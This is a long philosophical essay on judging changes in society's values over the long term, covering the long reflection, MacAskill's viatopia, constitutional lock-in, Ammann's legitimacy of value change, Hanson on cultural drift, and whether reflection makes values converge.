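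DiGiovanni agrees that we can trust our judgement about crossing roads, because we understand how traffic works and have crossed successfully many times. He thinks we become clueless when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about details we can't fill in. Comparing the effects of a value change over many centuries probably depends on such choices. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint on the value of the long-term future, cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political predictions declined towards chance within about five years.

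In the strongest version of its argument, the preprint instead takes this ignorance to mean that good and bad long-term futures are equally likely. Their expected value is then zero, so we can choose based on more predictable benefits. If the observer likewise set *p* at exactly 0.5, an irreversible change would be worth 0 and one certain unit of benefit would justify it, but that unit would not be enough if the observer gave *p* a range of 0.4 to 0.7.

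Even when the observer can give only a range of probabilities, a change's predictable effects can be enough to favour it if its less predictable effects fade. Suppose the observer is between 90% and 99% confident that a change will do good in its first century, and between 40% and 70% confident about every century after that. The first century is worth between 0.8 and 0.98 units. If the change matters equally in each of the next 99 centuries, those centuries together are worth between −19.8 and 39.6 units, and the first century hardly affects the result. But if its effect halves every century, all the later centuries together are worth only between −0.2 and 0.4 units. The change is then worth between 0.6 and 1.38 units in total. Because that whole range is above zero, maximality favours the change over leaving things alone.

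## Protecting later reflection instead of fixing particular values

An observer who can't tell whether a change is for the better may still be able to tell whether it leaves later people free to undo it. Some philosophers would make this the main aim of policy towards values. Instead of trying to settle which values are right, they would protect the ability of later people to work it out. Their argument has four premises:

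- Our values are probably mistaken somewhere, and we don't know where.
- Later people could find the mistakes if they had the time and freedom to look.
- They could correct them only if nobody had made the mistaken values permanent.
- Keeping correction possible costs less than the mistakes would.

Critics reject different premises of this approach. People whose tradition tells them to preserve what they inherited deny that their deepest values need correcting. Robin Hanson thinks values mostly drift, so he denies that later people will judge better than we do. He also thinks the most ambitious plan for keeping options open would require giving up far too much. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that there is a single answer to find. He adds that a society safe enough to reflect would already have closed off many of the options it would want to consider.

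### The long reflection

The most ambitious plan is the "long reflection", which Toby Ord and MacAskill have promoted. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, cites the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which defines it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation devotes itself to working out what is ultimately of value. People might want such a period before making an irreversible and immensely important decision, such as whether to spread to the stars.

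In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord places the long reflection after a time of extreme danger that he thinks began in 1945. He puts the risk for this century at one in six. The reflection can begin once people have brought the danger close to zero, and humanity would set out to fulfil its potential only afterwards. In an interview that Stocker quotes, MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, with much better technology and knowledge than ours. He thought this would be "actually absolutely nothing" compared with the billions of years humanity might last.

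Ten thousand years is 0.001% of a billion years, so even if nothing good happened during the reflection, it would be worth having if it made the rest of the future more than about 0.001% better. The danger matters far more than the time. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 80 million, so Ord has good reason to put safety first.

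Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposed lengths for the reflection, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the million years MacAskill mentioned as a possibility in 2018.

### A morally exploratory world

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a "morally exploratory world", which could keep changing while people think. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, lists its main features. Free speech helps better ideas spread. Fairly free migration lets people leave unattractive societies for better ones. Charter cities, which have their own laws, could try new cultural and political arrangements. MacAskill is wary of a world government, and of settling space soon, because the first settlers' rules might last.

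Such a world would produce the sort of evidence Anderson values, which comes from people who have lived under a practice and can leave it. But migration shows only what attracts people who can move. A rich country could still attract many migrants while treating animals or foreign workers terribly.

One of MacAskill's historical models is the Hundred Schools of Thought, the rival philosophies that flourished in China before the first emperor united it. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* points out that the same era is known as the Warring States period, and that Machiavelli's Italy had a similar mixture of new ideas and constant war. It suggests that the absence of an empire helps different values to flourish, though not that divided power always has this effect. If that is right, the conditions that encourage moral exploration may conflict with the safety that Ord wants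 to achieve first.

### Viatopia

MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) treats the long reflection as one example of a viatopia, an intermediate stage in which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares a viatopia to high ground, which lost travellers know will give them a view even if they don't know where they should end up.

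He contrasts this with two other attitudes. Utopians describe an ideal society and aim for it, and later generations usually find the result appalling. "Protopians", a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill likes much about this approach but thinks it will be inadequate if companies build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. Many huge problems would then arrive together, and people would need some way to decide which to tackle first.

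To describe a viatopia, he borrows an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's "primary goods" are things a rational person wants whatever else she wants, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill proposes a similar list for societies:

- Material abundance
- Scientific knowledge and technological capability
- The ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- The ability to gain from trade
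- Very low levels of catastrophic risk

These goods are useful to a society whatever its aims, including bad ones. A slaveholding empire would also benefit from wealth, science and peace with its rivals. MacAskill therefore adds conditions that help a society choose its aims well. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible and encourage people to reflect on their values. Its debates should favour better arguments over time, and its decisions should give people as much as possible of what they value. Finally, the institutions that support these conditions should be hard to overturn. MacAskill calls this list provisional. It is less neutral than the list of goods, since someone has to decide which arguments are better and many people do not want to reflect on their values.

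### Short pauses that grow

Today's governments are unlikely to agree to 10,000 years of philosophy. In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (Forethought, October 2025), MacAskill suggests starting with a short period of reflection and extending it step by step, much as a briefly secure regime could extend its hold on power. The country that leads in AI might pause its most advanced work for one month. By the end, its leaders might see that they needed another month, and later several more. Once AI had reached human level and was safe to rely on, that country might invite every other country to a one-month convention on how to govern the world afterwards. If the delegates needed longer, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate.

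A renewable pause is easier to imagine than a ban lasting decades, and people would decide on each extension with more knowledge than they had at the start. But it depends on many decisions in a row going the right way. If each period were twice as long as the one before, 16 renewals would carry a one-month pause past 10,000 years. If each renewal had an 80% chance of happening, the chance of all 16 would be less than 3%, and at 95% it would be 44%. Stopping early would do no harm if people had found what they were looking for, but they might also stop because a rival was catching up.

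MacAskill is unsure how long people would need. He says a few months might be enough if decision-makers trusted AI advisers, but thousands of years might be necessary if they wanted to do all the reflection themselves. Stefan Torges's essay *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought newsletter, November 2026) is subtitled "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." If people have to live with a value before they can judge it, as the parents in Paul's example have to raise a child, faster computers will not shorten the process much.

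In the fastest case Stocker considers, a computer the size of a planet could repeat all the human thought in history in a millionth of a second. By one estimate, that thought amounts to about 10³⁶ computations, and the computer could do 10⁴² every second. But somebody would first have to build it, and Stocker fears that people could commit themselves to a terrible future while doing so. He also doubts that more computation would solve moral philosophy.

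### The lock-in paradox

If a bare majority can abolish free speech, the first faction to win an election can end further reflection on values. Preventing lock-in therefore requires making some institutions hard to change, which is itself a mild form of lock-in.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill compared the task to that of the convention that wrote the US Constitution. Its delegates could lock in a process of deliberation that left room for experiments, without locking in an outcome. A rule that protects opposition newspapers, for example, leaves later people free to adopt almost any values, including ones its authors would have hated. The Corwin Amendment would have limited that freedom by protecting slavery.

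But the same Constitution shows how easily people can build an outcome into a process. It barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out any earlier amendment to change this. It also counted three fifths of the slaves when allotting seats in the House, which gave slaveholders extra influence over any decision about slavery. Even the requirement that three quarters of the states approve an amendment worked in the slaveholders' favour. In 1860, 15 of the 33 states allowed slavery. If all 15 had opposed an amendment to abolish it, the amendment would have needed the support of 45 other states, in a Union of 60.

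A society can reduce this problem by giving the strongest protection to the rules that let people object and leave, such as free speech, fair elections and the right to emigrate, and by keeping most other laws easy to change. It should also provide a slow way to amend the protected rules, in case they contain mistakes. This approach still isn't neutral, because someone who thinks that God forbids blasphemy will see free speech itself as a bad outcome.

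A strong central authority could guard the rules, but it would probably make the reflection worse. MacAskill told Wiblin that any single ruler is likely to have the wrong moral views, even after thinking hard about them. People who win supreme power are often cruel, and he thinks they are less likely to reflect well because nobody around them can push back. He would prefer to spread power widely, although he accepts that concentrating it isn't a crazy idea when many groups could cause a catastrophe.

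### Judging a change by how it came about

When an observer can't judge a new value directly, she can look at how people came to hold it. Four questions seem relevant:

- Were people informed about the facts, including what life was like for those affected?
- Did they change their minds without threats or manipulation?
- Could opponents criticise the change while it was happening, and can they still do so?
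- Do people who have lived with the new value endorse it afterwards?

Endorsement is weak evidence by itself, because successful indoctrination also produces it. It is stronger evidence if the answers to the other three questions are yes.

Nora Ammann develops a similar idea in *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of posts about AI systems that can influence what people value. She asks what makes the process of changing someone's values legitimate, much as political philosophers ask whether a government is legitimate. In her examples, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same value, so the problem in Elsa's case must be how she acquired it. Ammann thinks the main differences are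 how much each person directed the process and how much they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

Legitimacy comes in degrees on this account. Ammann's third character, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation algorithm repeatedly shows Finley videos about it. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the algorithm serves the company's interests and may exploit compulsive habits. Ammann finds the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

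Her central claim is that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Applied to a society, this gives a reason to object to locking in values, even good ones. A government that makes its citizens unable to revise their values takes control away from them, as the cult took it from Elsa.

Self-direction is harder to define for a society. Children absorb their first values without choosing them, and a minority may have to live with values it voted against. A society can offer both a real chance to change those values later. By this standard, British abolition did fairly well. Campaigners used petitions and public argument, and planters could answer them in Parliament. Enslaved people had no vote, but they had even less say when slavery was established.

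Some good changes fail the test, such as the end of slavery in many countries under British pressure and in the American South after it lost a war. Ammann accepts that her criterion would sometimes forbid an improvement. For example, it would normally rule out pressing a button that magically made everyone oppose war. She thinks ignoring legitimacy would risk much worse results. Her argument is more convincing for the button than for slavery, where respecting slaveholders' freedom to make up their own minds meant leaving other people enslaved.

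### When a fair process has a repugnant result

Suppose a country debates for 50 years whether to torture convicted murderers in public as entertainment. Everyone has seen what it would involve. The press is free, prisoners can vote, and opponents campaign throughout. A large majority comes to believe the torture is right, and still believes so 20 years after it begins. In this case, the answer to all four questions is yes.

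A defender of the criteria could insist that the debate must have had a hidden flaw. But if she says this whenever she dislikes a result, she is judging by results. She could instead accept that the change was an improvement, but then a fair process would be the only moral standard.

A better response is to treat the fairness of the process as evidence. Suppose good changes are three times as likely as bad ones to survive a process like this. Surviving it then triples the odds that a change is good. If the observer's credence that a change is good was 50%, it rises to 75%. If her credence that torture for entertainment is an improvement was 1%, it rises only to about 3%. On this reading, she can use the criteria to decide close cases, but they can't make a repugnant value acceptable.

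The country has at least left its opponents free to campaign for a reversal. That does not help the people it tortures in the meantime, so many of us would want a ban on torture that no majority could lift. Such a ban fixes a particular value, which a society can justify only if it trusts its own judgement about torture more than that of later majorities.

### A pause that nobody can end

Hanson's main objection to the long reflection is that it would itself become a kind of lock-in. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of his 2021 post, quotes his reasoning. In the modern world, many small choices in the same direction add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require controlling far more than nuclear weapons and pandemics, which Hanson thinks only a world government could do. People would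 get used to a static world of moral debate, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block that decision, and the reflection might last forever.

One participant replied that a long reflection could allow many changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse. The response was that hardly anything except extinction is irreversible if we allow for any amount of sacrifice to reverse it. Defenders would therefore have to say how much sacrifice is too much, and people with different values will weigh the sacrifices differently. Another participant pointed out that societies changed very little for most of human history, so a slow-changing world has precedent. But those societies did not have to hold back technologies they already knew how to build.

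Stocker argues that people would have to make the biggest decisions before the reflection could start. Ending the threat of nuclear war might require a world government or a single dominant power, and some supporters also expect people to improve their own intelligence first. But the long reflection is meant for deciding questions like whether to do either. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the idea, concludes more broadly that safety and keeping options open often conflict, so treating them as two stages with safety first may be a mistake.

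The reflection would also be hard to sustain. A group that broke the agreement and settled the galaxy first might gain enormously, and the more people expect somebody to do this, the less reason they have to hold back. Suppose 100 groups are able to do it, and each has a one in a million chance of breaking the agreement in any year. The chance that they all keep it for 10,000 years is about 37%. Stocker expects that preventing a breach would take authoritarian institutions.

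A long pause would also burden the people who live through it. Stocker quotes Alexander Herzen, a nineteenth-century Russian radical, who asked whether the living should be caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a floor for others to dance on. Some 500 generations might have to forgo new technologies for the sake of people they would never meet. A participant in the discussion of Hanson's post replied that a pause could be limited to the most powerful AI, while work on poverty and disease continued. But that limit may be hard to maintain. Another participant doubted that a society could fund research into Alzheimer's disease and forbid any treatment that let people live past 120.

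These objections are strong against a worldwide standstill lasting thousands of years, but much weaker against MacAskill's exploratory world or a temporary constitution, neither of which requires a society to stop changing.

### Cultural drift

Hanson's more recent worry is also a problem for the milder proposals. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he remarks that old people find their culture has changed around them, including what seemed to be its deepest values. Hanson (2024), in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, argues that cultural evolution drives these changes and that reason mostly does not. He thinks competition between many small cultures used to weed out harmful norms, because groups that adopted them shrank or copied their neighbours. Today a few large cultures dominate the world and their norms change fast, so a harmful change can spread far before anything stops it.

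If he is right, leaving values open hands them to a process that nobody directs rather than to wiser people. Later generations might undo our best values and feel sure they had made progress, like the historians in Schwitzgebel's random walk.

But the values we have now came from the same process, so drift is no reason to entrench them. Hanson recognises this. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that he has come to see his own culture as broken and can't stay loyal to its key norms. His standard for a healthy culture is also open to question, because a norm can help a group survive and multiply while making its members miserable, as slavery and conquest often did to the groups they subjected.

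Hanson's forecasts are disputed as well. He expects low birth rates to shrink the dominant culture until religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, replace it. A participant in *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* doubts this, because a lot can happen in 50 to 100 years and growing Amish communities might become more liberal.

Hanson can consistently fear drift and oppose the long reflection, a period in which people would choose their values by argument, because a world government that supervised everyone's moral debate would leave even fewer independent cultures to compete. His worry about drift better supports an exploratory world, provided its societies are separate enough to make different mistakes.

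### Traditions that value fidelity

Many people don't think of their deepest values as guesses that later generations should improve. An Orthodox Jew may believe that Jewish law came from God and that her task is to pass it on intact. She can agree that people often make moral mistakes, but she will count abandoning the law as one of them.

Supporters of reflection can reply that she also benefits from keeping options open. If most of the world holds the wrong faith or none, she has good reason to oppose locking in the majority's values. This gives a minority tradition a reason to cooperate, but it gives none to a tradition that already dominates its society and could make itself permanent.

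The hardest disputes concern children. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The parents believed that high school would expose the children to worldly values and endanger their salvation. On Ammann's account, the children need enough knowledge of other ways of life to be able to change course. Their parents may think that this knowledge is what would lead them astray. A state can't both meet that need and satisfy the parents, so a policy of protecting reflection is not neutral.

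### Who reflects, and from where

Reflection may also inherit the biases of the society that carries it out. Aristotle was brilliant and took ethics seriously, yet he defended the slavery on which his society depended. Stocker asks why philosophers in the long reflection would do better. If people had reached that period by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs, the philosophers would have a strong motive to conclude that those AIs did not matter. He also suspects that good philosophy needs the pressures of a particular time and place, so a world arranged for calm debate might produce less of it.

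A long reflection might be the work of a small educated class, much as the Renaissance involved few of the Europeans alive at the time. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that most people are unwilling or unable to hold such a discussion, and that even the more enlightened can't agree on anything important. These concerns are reasons to include people with different interests, and to give weight to what people learn from living under a practice as well as from arguing about it. But people formed our current values with even less reflection and under the same kinds of bias, so these concerns don't justify preferring those values.

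Another reader asked whether a viatopia should ever end, since a society might mistake a narrow vision for an excellent one and settle on it too soon. Stocker also wonders why people who had spent 10,000 years searching together for the good would want to stop. If they did stop, they would need some sign that they had finished. An obvious sign would be agreement among people who had started with very different values, but they might never agree.

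## Whether reflection leads people to the same values

If people would eventually agree on the same values wherever they started, it matters much less which values a society holds today. Suppose a campaign brings about a good change in values, worth 10 units a century for 100 centuries. If later reflection would have led people to the same values after 5 centuries anyway, the campaign makes a difference for only 5 of the 100 centuries, so its contingency is 0.05 and it is worth 50 units. If nothing else would have produced the change, its contingency is 1 and it is worth 1,000. A harmful change also does less damage if people later converge on the right values, because they will correct it.

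An observer who is 90% confident of convergence should value the campaign at 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 145 units. Of these, 100 come from the case in which people never converge. But in that case she may have trouble saying what the units measure. If careful people still end up with different values, and no moral facts favour one side, the campaign improves the world only by some people's standards.

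### What counts as convergence

In Forethought's essay on convergence, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to understand accurately what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, or WAM-convergence. They assume "reasonably good conditions", meaning that nothing, such as an early lock-in, has already put the best futures out of reach.

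Each part can fail separately, since people might all agree on a mistake or agree on the truth and ignore it. If each part had a 60% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about 22%.

WAM-convergence also requires an unusual kind of motivation, which philosophers call *de dicto*. A person motivated *de dicto* wants to do whatever is best, and changes course when she finds she was wrong about what that is. Someone who helps the poor because she cares about the poor is instead motivated to do good *de re*, and might carry on even if she learned that something else did more good.

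A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay expected such convergence. Some thought that even a global dictator would probably work out what was valuable and pursue it. But people tend to expect others to come to share their opinions. *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (Rogers, Moore and Norton, 2017) reports six studies covering political views, scientific beliefs and tastes in products and entertainment. Participants thought that future people were more likely to share their views than to oppose them. This tendency was stronger than the tendency to overestimate how many people agree with us now, and it was strongest when people regarded their view as objective. A field experiment on political donations, with 660,542 people, suggested that it also affects behaviour. People with opposing views can't both be right about what future people will think, so their confidence that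 others will come to agree is poor evidence that they will. However, the studies measured expectations, so they don't show what careful reflection would produce.

### Agreement today

Humans can seem to have nearly the same values already. People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disagreements, such as those over euthanasia, are partly about the likely consequences.

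Forethought replies that people agree on these goods because they are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure makes a life go well, will welcome a cure for malaria, and so will someone who thinks a good life means getting what you want. If technology allowed people to redesign their lives completely, the hedonist might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left, which the other might consider almost worthless. They could agree on many improvements before reaching a point where the best future on one view rules out the best future on the other. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform, as when the Mormon Church changed its position on plural marriage.

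People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their values could still move far apart. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. The essay describes reflection as a partly random walk, like the one that can make drifting values look like progress. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, a reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) points out that the expected distance between two such walkers grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart.

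This picture assumes that no argument pulls everyone the same way. If each round of reflection moved a person's view one unit up or down a scale at random, two people who started together would typically be about 14 units apart after 100 rounds. If each round also moved both of them a tenth of the way towards a common point, the gap would level off at about 3 units. Even a weak pull would keep people fairly close, so the disagreement is about whether such a pull exists.

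Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, let us observe the first few steps of reflection. A random sample of citizens answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts, and answer the survey again. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) studied more than 500 American voters who spent a long weekend deliberating on five national issues. The voters' opinions on policy became much less polarised, and the study included a control group who did not deliberate. But in *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined 2,601 pairings of a discussion group with an issue, from 21 polls, and found only a slight tendency for opinions within a group to become more alike. Both studies cover a few days of discussion about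 policies, and new facts can change someone's mind about a policy without changing her values, so we can't infer much from either result about reflection lasting centuries.

### Past progress

The World Values Survey has found that as countries industrialise, and later move into knowledge work, their people tend to become more secular and to care more about self-expression and less about survival. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago. If wisdom and education are causing these changes, we might expect the changes to continue.

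Forethought offers explanations for the spread of liberal values on which reflection might not lead people to the same values. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave, and other values could easily have spread instead, for instance if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may suit economies that need educated workers, in which case they could lose their advantage once machines do the work. Or countries may have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely.

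Recent data also cast doubt on the trend. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. They found that values had diverged overall, most of all on tolerance and self-expression. The gap widened especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more alike. A believer in convergence could reply that all countries are changing in the same direction and the West started earlier, so the gap has widened but will later close. Reflection is also only one influence on the survey answers, alongside schooling, propaganda and prosperity, so the surveys are better evidence against the claim that values are already converging than against the claim that ideal reflection would make them converge.

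Even if past improvements had a reliable cause, that cause may not correct the mistakes that remain. Many groups won better treatment by protesting, but people who might never exist can't campaign to be born, and a company could design digital minds that enjoy their servitude and so wouldn't protest.

The reader who worked out the distances suggested two other causes that might continue. As people become richer and happier, they have more time to think about ethics, and a few people who actively seek the good may slowly persuade the rest. Moorhouse answered that ethics still has to compete with other ways of spending leisure, and that bad ideas may spread more easily than true ones. The behaviour of the very rich supports his first point. By Forethought's figures, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion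 a year, or 6% of those earnings.

### If there are moral facts, and if there are none

Forethought's main argument is that convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, moral facts don't depend on what people want, so the correct view would probably strike most people as strange or even alien, and they might not act on it even if they came to know it.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs always motivate people. Internalists think that anyone who believes an act is wrong has at least some motivation to avoid it. If so, people may prefer not to learn what is right, just as some avoid conversations about how much they should give to charity. Externalists think that a person can sincerely believe an act is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it, so everyone might learn the moral truth and act as before. Superintelligent advisers might not help much,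 because people could choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do. Conclusions that took millions of years of thought might also be hard to explain, which Forethought compares to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

A realist could object that human equality would have seemed alien to Aristotle, yet billions of people now accept it and many have made sacrifices for it. This shows that a strange idea can come to motivate people, but the change took more than two thousand years, and the people who benefit from equality could argue for it.

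If there are no moral facts, people's values have nothing independent to converge on. No future can match everybody's present preferences, so an anti-realist who hopes for convergence has to expect different people to reach the same values by reflecting. Forethought thinks ethics leaves too many questions open for them to do so. Even two convinced utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce most of them. People who aren't utilitarians would also have to agree on what matters besides happiness and how much weight to give it.

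Suppose there are 20 such questions and two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, independently. They have about a 12% chance of agreeing on all 20, but about a 99% chance of agreeing on at least 15. Forethought's pessimism therefore depends on its earlier claim that one serious mistake can ruin most of a future's value. If getting 15 questions right were nearly as good as getting all 20 right, agreeing on most questions would be enough.

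Philosophers have reflected on these questions more than most people, and they remain divided. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey of 1,785 philosophers. About 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules) and 31% consequentialism (which judges acts by their results). On moral realism, 62% were in favour and 26% against. They agreed more on some practical questions, with 75% opposing capital punishment. But they split almost evenly between accepting meat-eating and favouring vegetarianism or veganism.

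This is fairly good evidence that spending a career on skilled argument does not lead philosophers to agree on moral theory. It is weaker evidence about ideal reflection, since philosophers have short lives and can build careers on disagreeing. The agreement on capital punishment is no stronger as evidence about ideal reflection, because the respondents have similar educations and mostly live in similar societies.

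### Whether one person's ideal values are settled

Even one person, reflecting twice from the same starting point, might reach different values each time. This is a central worry in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay on the view that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealised version of her would value.

The view works well for simple mistakes. If Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a robot without feelings, he would stop wanting this once he knew. But suppose a novel with no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Reading it might be part of ideal reflection, or it might be a kind of brainwashing. She would call the change insight afterwards, but she can't check that opinion or her current one against an independent truth, because on this view her idealised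 values determine the right answer.

She therefore needs some way to choose the procedure for reflecting. Carlsmith considers three:

- Give her full information. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to build tiny mirrored machines that compute something no human can understand, and who insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It is unclear whether this "galaxy Joe" is wiser than Carlsmith or has simply become an alien. Two fully informed versions of a person might also disagree because they learned things in a different order.
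- Use the procedure she favours now. But she may be torn between several, and she could be wrong about which to trust.
- Use the procedure she would favour after ideal reflection. This is circular, like letting the best voting system decide which voting system is best. A victim of brainwashing could also approve of the process that changed her.

Carlsmith accepts that the procedures might lead to similar results. Even if they don't, the results may overlap a great deal, since hardly any plausible version of him would want to torture cats. Where the results differ, he thinks a person has to choose her values, because there is no answer for her to discover. If he is right, we can still use idealised values to judge that some changes in a society's values are bad, but we may not be able to judge other changes this way.

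*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on anti-realism, uses the term "under-defined" for values like these. It describes a person reflecting in a mansion by a lake, with an AI adviser and simulated copies of herself who could meet the same ideas in a different order. Even there, she would have to choose between reflecting alone, which could make her lonely, and inviting friends, who could sway her. With the outside world on pause, she might also lose the sense of urgency that made her an altruist. According to the essay, there is no single correct point at which to stop being open-minded and form convictions.

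Experiments show that the order and wording of questions affect even experts' moral judgements. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested professional philosophers and other academics on runaway trolley dilemmas and a version of a problem from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the original problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between a programme that would save exactly 200 of them and a gamble with the same average result. When the question described the first programme as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% chose it when the question described it as letting 400 die.

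Wording and order both substantially affected the philosophers' judgments, and the effects were no smaller than those among the other academics. Making the philosophers wait and asking them to think about different ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects, and neither did expertise on the issues. A questionnaire with a short delay is far from ideal reflection, in which someone could point out the inconsistency and the philosopher could think about it for years. But the results make it harder to assume that skilled reasoners will reach the same conclusions regardless of how they approach a question.

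### Promoting one's own values

If reflection won't bring others round, people have a reason to spread their own values now. In April 2013 Brian Tomasik argued on his website, Reducing Suffering, that doing so is often more important than preventing human extinction. His example is Bob, a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Let *P* be the chance that humans colonise space, and *U*/*N* the share of those who decide its future who agree with Bob. If he considers any other future almost worthless, the expected value of the future for him is

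*P* × *U*/*N*

Work against extinction raises *P*, and promoting utilitronium raises *U*. Since Bob cares about the product, he should choose whichever work produces the larger percentage increase. Tomasik guesses that an organisation with millions of dollars would be lucky to improve the odds of survival by 0.1%, but might increase the number of supporters by 1% to 10%. The second estimate depends on the group being small. If Bob already had 50 million allies, 50,000 converts would add only 0.1%.

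The result also changes if other futures are worth something to Bob. Suppose one person in 100,000 shares his values, and an ordinary future is worth a ten-thousandth of his ideal one. Work against extinction is then 11 times as valuable as in the simple formula. If that work raises the odds of survival by 0.1%, promoting his values is better only if it increases the number of supporters by more than 1.1%.

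Tomasik's argument for winning converts today depends on the share of people who will hold his values in the far future. If people's values converged anyway, today's converts would make no difference and the argument would fail. Tomasik answers that organisms have to understand the physical world to survive, but no similar pressure pushes them towards the values he cares about. He compares values to the wind, but if they change that easily, his converts' values may not last either. He replies that some future power might lock in its values. His argument therefore works best if values don't converge but do eventually stop changing.

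In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) wrote that changing long-term social values was unlikely to be a reasonable goal. He found it far-fetched, but his main objection was that success would not be particularly desirable. In February of that year, he had given two reasons why the future might be good in *Why might the future be good?*. People who want the best for themselves might bargain their way to a world that is good to live in, or altruists with values broadly like his might use their influence well. If either is right, he can hope for a good future without changing anyone's values.

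Tomasik later added a note to his essay that partly concedes the point. He now disagrees with the essay insofar as it encourages people to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each group gains by pushing its own cause but all would do better by cooperating. If two equal groups each spend a million dollars winning over the other's supporters, they may end up where they began, having spent money that could have gone to something both wanted. He makes an exception for arguments and thought experiments that help people discover what they really care about. But if Carlsmith is right, there may be no settled answer about what some of those people really care about.

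### Which possibility to act on

Forethought rejects the idea that someone who expects no convergence should gain as much power as she can. Its argument compares three scenarios. In the first, beings with different preferences hardly converge. In the second, humans converge with each other but not with AIs or aliens. In the third, a fairly high proportion of humans, AIs and aliens converge.

Suppose the first scenario holds and a person has a billionth of the world's power. Forethought assumes that the future is on track to be, by her values, 10⁻⁸ as good as it would be if she had all the power. If she spends her life seeking power and multiplies her share by 100, the future's value rises to 10⁻⁶, a gain of about one millionth of the best possible result.

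The third scenario supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that, if it survives, the future will be a tenth as good as it could be. The future's expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. To add one millionth to that figure, a person would have to raise the chance of survival by one part in 100,000, because 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶, or raise the quality of a surviving future by slightly more than one part in a million. Forethought thinks a person who devotes her life to the problem can do better than this, so she can achieve more in the third scenario than power-seeking would achieve in the first.

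The conclusion can hold even if convergence is unlikely. Suppose she could raise the chance of survival by one part in 10,000, which would be worth 10⁻⁵ in the third scenario. If she considers only these two scenarios, working on survival has the higher expected value as long as her credence in the third is above 1/11, or about 9%. But one part in 10,000 is a large effect for one person. Forethought asks about an effect of one part in 100,000, and even at that size, 20,000 people each achieving it would remove the entire 20% risk.

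The comparison also assumes that a millionth of the best future matters equally in both scenarios. In the first, the best future is what she would create with total power, and in the third it is what many kinds of beings would endorse. Comparing the two raises the same difficulty as comparing rival moral views. MacAskill says that he would care less about the far future in the first scenario, where his reflective values would probably be closer to common sense. This gives him a further reason to act as if the third were true, but it gives no such reason to somebody who would care just as much in the first. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole* makes the related point that acting as if there were moral facts to find is a wager suitable only for people without firm moral convictions, since others have something to lose.

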